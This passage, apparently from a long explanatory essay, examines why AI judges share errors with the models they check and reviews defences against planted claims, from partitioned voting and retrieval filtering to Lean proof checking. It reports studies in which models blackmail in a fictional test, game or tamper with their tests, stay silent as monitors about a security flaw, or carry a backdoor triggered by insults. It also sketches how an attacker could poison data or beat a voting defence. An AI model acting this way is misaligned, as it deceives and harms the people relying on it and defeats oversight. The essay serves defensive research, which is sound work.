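|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the text. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read about good behaviour chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read about bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one after fine-tuning, so the harm from negative text, which was small and limited to familiar situations, was gone by the end of training. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, and they tested choices between two written options,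 which is very different from testing actions.

OpenAI continued training a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, on 230,000 of the same documents. In one, an AI monitor stays silent about a security flaw in another system's code, behaviour a developer would fear in a judge. The documents had the expected effects on the original multiple-choice questions, though the effects were smaller. In more realistic conversations and tasks, OpenAI found no consistent difference between the models trained on good and bad examples. Later training in mathematics, coding and reasoning mattered more.

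Anthropic's results were more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AIs. This cut its rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%, and the improvements from such documents lasted through later training. They suspect that the original model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in fiction. Anthropic's documents may have had more effect than OpenAI's because they explained the reasons for good behaviour in some detail, but the companies also used different models and tests.

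Training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can change how it acts, even without examples to copy. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on one of two sets of documents. The first said that Claude often games its tests and the second said that it never does, but neither showed how. In the largest model, the rate of gaming rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set and fell to 3.5% with the second. Realistic fine-tuning then removed the worst behaviour, including attempts to tamper with the tests, and left only weak traces of the rest.

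Training text can affect a model's behavior even if it isn't about AI. In *Story Imprinting*, 100 of 6,000 stories featured a human adviser who began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on these stories gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. The insult worked as a backdoor trigger, but a reader checking the stories one by one might have taken them for ordinary fiction.

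### From accident to exploitation

The shared errors in these studies arose by accident. None of the studies of judges had a model search for mistakes that its judge would miss, so the claim that a model under review could exploit shared errors is an inference.

The closest evidence comes from a coding test by Hu, Wright and colleagues, in which models could see the program that graded them, along with comments explaining a flaw in it. The model trained on descriptions of gaming tried to exploit the flaw in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. Models can exploit a flaw they can see, though they rarely did so here. A mistake that a model shares with its judge is harder to exploit deliberately, because the model would have to recognise that its answer was wrong and predict that the judge would accept it.

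Training can favour such mistakes without any intent by the model. Suppose a developer takes the weaker model's answers from the example above and trains only on those the judge approves. Of every 100 answers, 64 remain, and 9 of those are wrong, so the error rate falls from 40% to 14%. But if the developer then uses the same judge to check the remaining answers, and the judge is consistent, it will approve all nine wrong answers again and the data will appear to contain no errors.

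An outsider could also plant the error that both models share. If a chatbot recommends the herbal extract because of the company's pages, a judge that learned from the same pages may approve the recommendation. Adding more such judges can't raise the likelihood ratio above the limit set by the shared risk. A debate between the two models might not help either, since plausible planted beliefs usually survived debate in the experiments on Llama. However, planted beliefs about capitals often didn't determine a model's decisions, so the effect of planted beliefs on a judge's verdicts would have to be tested.

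### When a similar judge is still useful

Judging an answer can be easier than producing one. A person who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished one, and a judge can test a computer program that it couldn't have written. Kim and colleagues' marking method rules out this advantage because their judge only compared answers with its own. A judge that reads the reasoning behind an answer may recognise a correct solution that it would not have found.

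In Anthropic research by Kutasov and colleagues, the same model was author and reviewer. Claude wrote advice about ethical dilemmas, then rewrote it using the relevant part of Anthropic's principles. Models trained on the unrevised advice misbehaved in 19% of tests, compared with about 1% for models trained on the rewritten advice. The reviewer shared all of the author's training but also had a written standard to compare the draft with.

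The advantage is smaller for facts that a judge can't work out or look up. Deciding whether a chatbot is right about the herbal extract takes the same evidence as answering the question. Goel and colleagues add that similarity may matter even when checking is easier, because a judge may rate solutions more highly when their style is like its own.

A model trained on another model's labels can avoid some of that model's mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller models that were right about 79% of the time, and the larger models' accuracy rose from 75% to 82.5%. They improved most on tasks where the larger and smaller models had made different mistakes before training.

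Disagreement between judges also remains informative. In the invented example, the judge rejects 77.5% of the weaker model's wrong answers and 8% of its right ones, so a rejection counts about 9 to 1 against an answer. Without the extra shared errors, it would count 10.5 to 1, so those errors weaken rejections much less than approvals. For the stronger model, though, more than two-thirds of the rejected answers are correct. In that case, the judge can suggest which answers a human should review, but it shouldn't make the final decision.

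A judge's own uncertainty can serve the same purpose. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on six of the seven graded sets, both decision models were wrong more often when they were less confident. But on all seven, the language models were most likely to repeat Jev's errors when Jev was most confident. A reviewer who looks only at doubtful or disputed verdicts will therefore find many errors but miss most of the errors that the models share.

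## Tests of countermeasures: checks that share less with the claim

Judges trained on the same text as the model they review tend to miss the same errors, so a developer who wants a better check should look for one that doesn't depend on that text. A second chatbot has learned from most of the same web text as the first, while a proof checker hasn't learned from any text. In general, checks that share less with the claim cost more or cover fewer claims.

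### A second model, and what separate data would take

Asking another company's model is easy and helps catch errors that come from one company's own data and fine-tuning. It does little to check the claim about the herbal extract, because both models may have learned from the same two hundred pages.

The models that come closest to having truly separate training data are those trained only on old books. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text came from books digitised by Harvard's library. The corpus has 54 billion tokens, about a hundredth as many as Olmo 3's.

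Even this model isn't fully separate from modern ones. Luo and colleagues turned it into an assistant by training it on example questions and answers. Each answer could contain only words from the historical passage behind it, plus a short list of words such as "the". But Claude wrote the questions for the first set of examples, and a modern judge model chose which answers to keep. The developer of GPT-1900, a similar model, fine-tuned it on answers that modern models had written freely.

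A developer could perhaps train a verifier for medical claims on licensed journals and trial reports instead of web pages. The developer would still need a lot of general text to teach it the language, and would have to keep other companies' models out of the filtering, fine-tuning and grading.

### Voting among models that share no documents

A developer can also divide one corpus so that no two models train on the same document. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a fixed formula to assign each training example to one of $k$ parts, based only on the example's content. The developer trains one model on each part and uses the answer that gets the most votes. Adding or removing an example changes only one part, and therefore one model and at most one vote.

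If the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the result can't change as long as the number of added or removed examples is at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Suppose 1,000 models vote 600 to 400. Each planted document can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, so it takes at least 100 documents to tie the vote at 500 each. The answer therefore stays the same with up to 100 planted documents if ties go to the original winner, and up to 99 if they don't. This holds whatever the documents contain and however much the attacker knows.

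Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, which is more than this vote is guaranteed to withstand, though a vote of 750 to 250 could withstand them. The guarantee assumes the worst case, that a single document can corrupt a model, whereas in those experiments even 100 documents failed to corrupt one. If the formula scattered 250 documents at random over 1,000 parts, about 221 models would receive any, and most of those would receive only one. If corrupting each model still took 250 documents, an attacker would have to plant well over 200,000 to change the result. An attacker who knew the formula would need only about 25,000, by rewording each document until the formula assigned it to a chosen part, so the developer should keep the formula secret. These estimates may be too high, because each of the 1,000 models would see far less clean text than the models in the experiments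 did.

The vote would work rather well for the herbal extract. The company's 200 pages would reach about 181 models, and more than 800 would have no training data about the extract. If "I don't know" counts as an answer, it would probably win easily. But a genuine drug with only 200 accurate pages would lose in the same way, because the method protects a verifier from obscure falsehoods partly by preventing it from learning obscure facts.

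Levine and Feizi's tests on pictures show what the division costs when a task needs a lot of data.

| Task | Parts | Training pictures per part | Accuracy of the vote | Added or removed pictures tolerated, for at least half of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Animals and vehicles | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
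| Animals and vehicles | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Animals and vehicles | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | none |

A model can learn to recognise a handwritten 7 from a few examples, but recognising a frog takes many more, and learning language is much closer to the harder task. If Olmo 3's developers had split its corpus into 1,000 parts, each would have had a little over 5 billion tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per weight, that suits a model with roughly 250 million weights, less than half the size of the smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained.

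Training the panel need not take long, because small models train quickly. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained 16 narrow image models in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide model. But the panel is slower to answer. The 16 models took 119 seconds to classify a test set that the single model finished in 15. A method that needs much less computation and has equally strong guarantees may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on all defences of this kind and argues that, if the limit is real, voting comes within a constant factor of it.

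*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to models that write text. The researchers divided 50,000 examples of how to choose a software tool into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small Olmo model on each. For the typical test question, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples to make the panel of 500 copies choose a different tool. The panel chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. But on one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. A developer could reduce that time by running the copies simultaneously on many processors.

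Longer answers are harder to protect, because changing one word changes what every model writes next. In another test, with 20 copies and one altered example, the guarantee covered the exact wording of only about the first six tokens. The vote did better against an actual attack than it was guaranteed to. When Ghitu and Wicker altered a tenth of the fine-tuning data, the attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and at most 6% against the panel.

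All 500 copies in the tool experiment began as the same pretrained model, so they would all have inherited any belief planted in its pretraining data. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning examples. Extending it to web pages would require pretraining each model on the panel separately.

### Retrieval that keeps sources apart

A retrieval system can keep sources apart without training anything, because it can read each page separately. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, do this in four steps:

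1. The model answers the question several times, using one search result each time.
2. A smaller model compares the answers in pairs and marks the pairs that contradict each other.
3. A program finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages.
4. The model writes the final answer from those pages alone.

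If eight of ten pages report that no trial supports the extract and two promote it, the system drops those two. Shen and colleagues proved that when at most a fifth of the pages are corrupt and the comparisons are accurate enough, the chance that a corrupt page gets through falls exponentially with the number of pages. If the comparisons were perfect, the method would work against any minority of corrupt pages.

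To meet the accuracy condition with eight honest pages, the comparing model can wrongly report a contradiction between two of them in at most about 6% of cases, and the limit gets tighter as pages are added. The model that Shen and colleagues used scored 91% on standard comparison tests and 70% on deliberately difficult ones. Those scores also count other kinds of mistake, so they don't prove that the model fails the condition, but they suggest that any margin is small. In the team's experiments, the system resisted attacks better than earlier defences and stayed accurate when nobody attacked.

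In a data void, the same method could make matters worse. If the company owns eight of the ten results, its pages form the largest consistent set, and the system discards the trial registry. Shen and colleagues accept that no accurate defence is possible when most of the pages are corrupt, and they rely on search engines to keep such pages from ranking highly. Search engines do this least well when a page has few rivals. Counting root sources instead of pages, as with "Wilhelm", would count the company's eight pages as one. The four steps include no such count, and to add it, the system would have to discover that the eight websites had one owner.

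*ShieldRAG* (2026) describes a system that drafts several possible answers, then searches again for evidence on each. A second search for "no trial supports this extract" might find the registry even if the first search returned only the company's pages, but it can't find a refutation if nobody has written one.

Tests of such defences can also reward a system for refusing every question, since it then never repeats a planted claim. *PRA-RAG* (2026) therefore sets a minimum accuracy that a defence must keep while it reduces the attacker's success.

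### Weighing sources, and who keeps the list

Another approach is to let the model judge which sources deserve trust, but the evidence for this is weak so far. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which a model rated the trustworthiness of the documents it had retrieved before rewriting its answers. Its score on a test of common misconceptions rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) summarises several other studies. Khan and colleagues found that models consistently prefer some named sources to others, but that the framing of a question also strongly affects them. Zhou and colleagues found that models can learn whom to trust from a record of past answers. Another study, Learn2Discern, distinguished misjudging a source's reliability from failing to use a correct judgement. It also identified a basic weakness of giving each source a single rating,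 which is that a source can be reliable on one subject and not on another.

A developer could avoid relying on the model's judgement by giving it a list of trusted sources, but this moves power to whoever keeps the list. A company that can no longer sway the model by publishing more pages can lobby the list's keeper or buy a publication already on the list. A government could write the list itself and leave out its critics. Honest keepers make mistakes too, and many would have included *Cureus*, the medical journal that cited bixonimania.

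The objection is serious, but a verifier without an explicit list also favours some sources, through its search engine's ranking and its developer's filters. A published list at least lets outsiders see which sources are missing and argue about it. Separate lists for separate subjects would limit the damage any one keeper could do, and a reader could consult two verifiers with different lists. None of the tests above measured whether these measures work.

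### Text from before the claim

A corpus that ends before a campaign begins can't contain material from that campaign. Filtering by date is attractive because nobody has to judge which sources are honest, but it works only if the text is as old as its label.

Text dated before a model's cutoff often contains later material. A modern library may add notes to an old book, and a catalogue may give a whole journal the year of its first issue. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, which has a 1913 cutoff, to journals dated this way. The model had learned about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 from later volumes. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model trained on text from before 1931, and Luo and colleagues report that it could name the American president of 1936. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) mentions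 a collection of Chinese texts from before 1424 in which 19% of the documents contained eighteenth-century editing.

Overall, though, the leaks were small. Luo and colleagues tested several historical models on events that a modern model could identify and date. None of the historical models identified and dated more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. The larger problem was that they also did poorly on events before their cutoffs. TypewriterLM got at most 6.2% of those right, and Talkie, the larger model, 34.5%. On easy school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43% before fine-tuning, compared with 77% for a modern Qwen model with about half as many weights.

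An ordinary chatbot from before a recent campaign would do as a verifier, if its developer still offered it, so the training cutoff doesn't need to be as early as 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists a family of models with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. But a model from 2023 would rightly not recognise bixonimania, and it would be just as unfamiliar with a genuine disease first described in 2025, so a reader can't use its ignorance to judge whether a new claim is false or merely new. A cutoff also doesn't help with errors that were already in the record.

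Limiting a web search by date is easier than training a model, but much less reliable. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of two search engines on questions whose answers became known only after the chosen date.

| Search engine | Questions | Major later information on at least one page | Answer given directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 393 | 71% | 41% |
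| DuckDuckGo | 389 | 81% | 55% |

Pages kept an old date after their owners had updated them, or showed links to newer stories beside an old one. A stricter filter helps, but *OracleProto* (2026) still found later facts in 1.37% of 10,000 search results that passed its filter. If leaks were independent, a verifier that read ten of these results would have a 13% chance of seeing at least one leak. Searching a stored copy of the web, such as an old Common Crawl archive, avoids the problem of updated pages, and published hashes can show that nobody has changed the copy since.

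### A checker that has read nothing

Some claims can be checked without relying on published text. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. The amount of text claiming that a theorem is true has no effect on whether the kernel accepts a proof of it.

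On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's Claude, and its 17 million lines of Lean were far more than anyone could read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct because the formal statement was right, the code compiled, the code proved that statement, and several checkers accepted the proof.

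Using several checkers matters because the kernel is a program and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people found a number of these bugs in 2026, when AI models became good at looking for them. Some mathematicians worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof, though Breitner hadn't seen one do so unless somebody asked it to. Different programmers wrote the checkers in different programming languages, so a proof that exploited a bug in one would probably fail in another. Wheeler's second compiler is based on the same idea. Two of the checkers also came with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is sound.

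Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of these checks with Claude Code, so a Claude product helped test a proof that Claude had helped write. That would be a serious weakness if the test relied on a judge model's opinion, but it mattered little here because the results came from the checkers, and dozens of other people compiled the same code and obtained the same proof file. Sutherland (2026) published the logs in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. They show that all 175,187 modules passed the kernel and that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms.

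A person still has to decide whether the formal statement means what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but the code also allows zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ makes the statement false, so Lean would never accept a proof of it. A statement that is true but weaker than the one the author announces is more dangerous, because Lean will then accept the proof. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

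The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and the party claiming the proof had no part in writing it. Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof appeared, and experts had examined it. Two separate programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement exactly.

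The company Axiom announced an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very long theorem about symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI also wrote. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of some of the groups, and thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. The proof is evidence because a wrong definition would usually make the theorem false and impossible to prove, but it is weaker evidence than having people write and examine the statement beforehand.

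The work needed to produce a formal proof has fallen quickly. Hales estimates that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Lean still can't check whether an extract prevents migraine, because that doesn't follow from any axioms.

### Measuring and asking

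For most factual claims, the equivalent of the kernel is taking a measurement or asking someone who knows, such as by calling Guttenberg's office about "Wilhelm".

For the extract, a clinical trial would be such a measurement, because patients' headaches don't depend on how many pages the company has published. If a well-run trial detects a real benefit 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16, slightly less than the example verifier's 19 without planting. But the errors of separate trials can be independent, in which case three positive results have a combined ratio of 4,096, compared with 8.6 for three chatbots exposed to the same campaign.

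Trials take months or years, and most readers can't run one, so they have to rely on published results. Those results are text, which the company can again influence by choosing what to publish. If it ran 60 trials of a useless extract, it could expect three positive results by chance and publish only those. A reader could look for the other 57 in a registry that lists trials before they begin.
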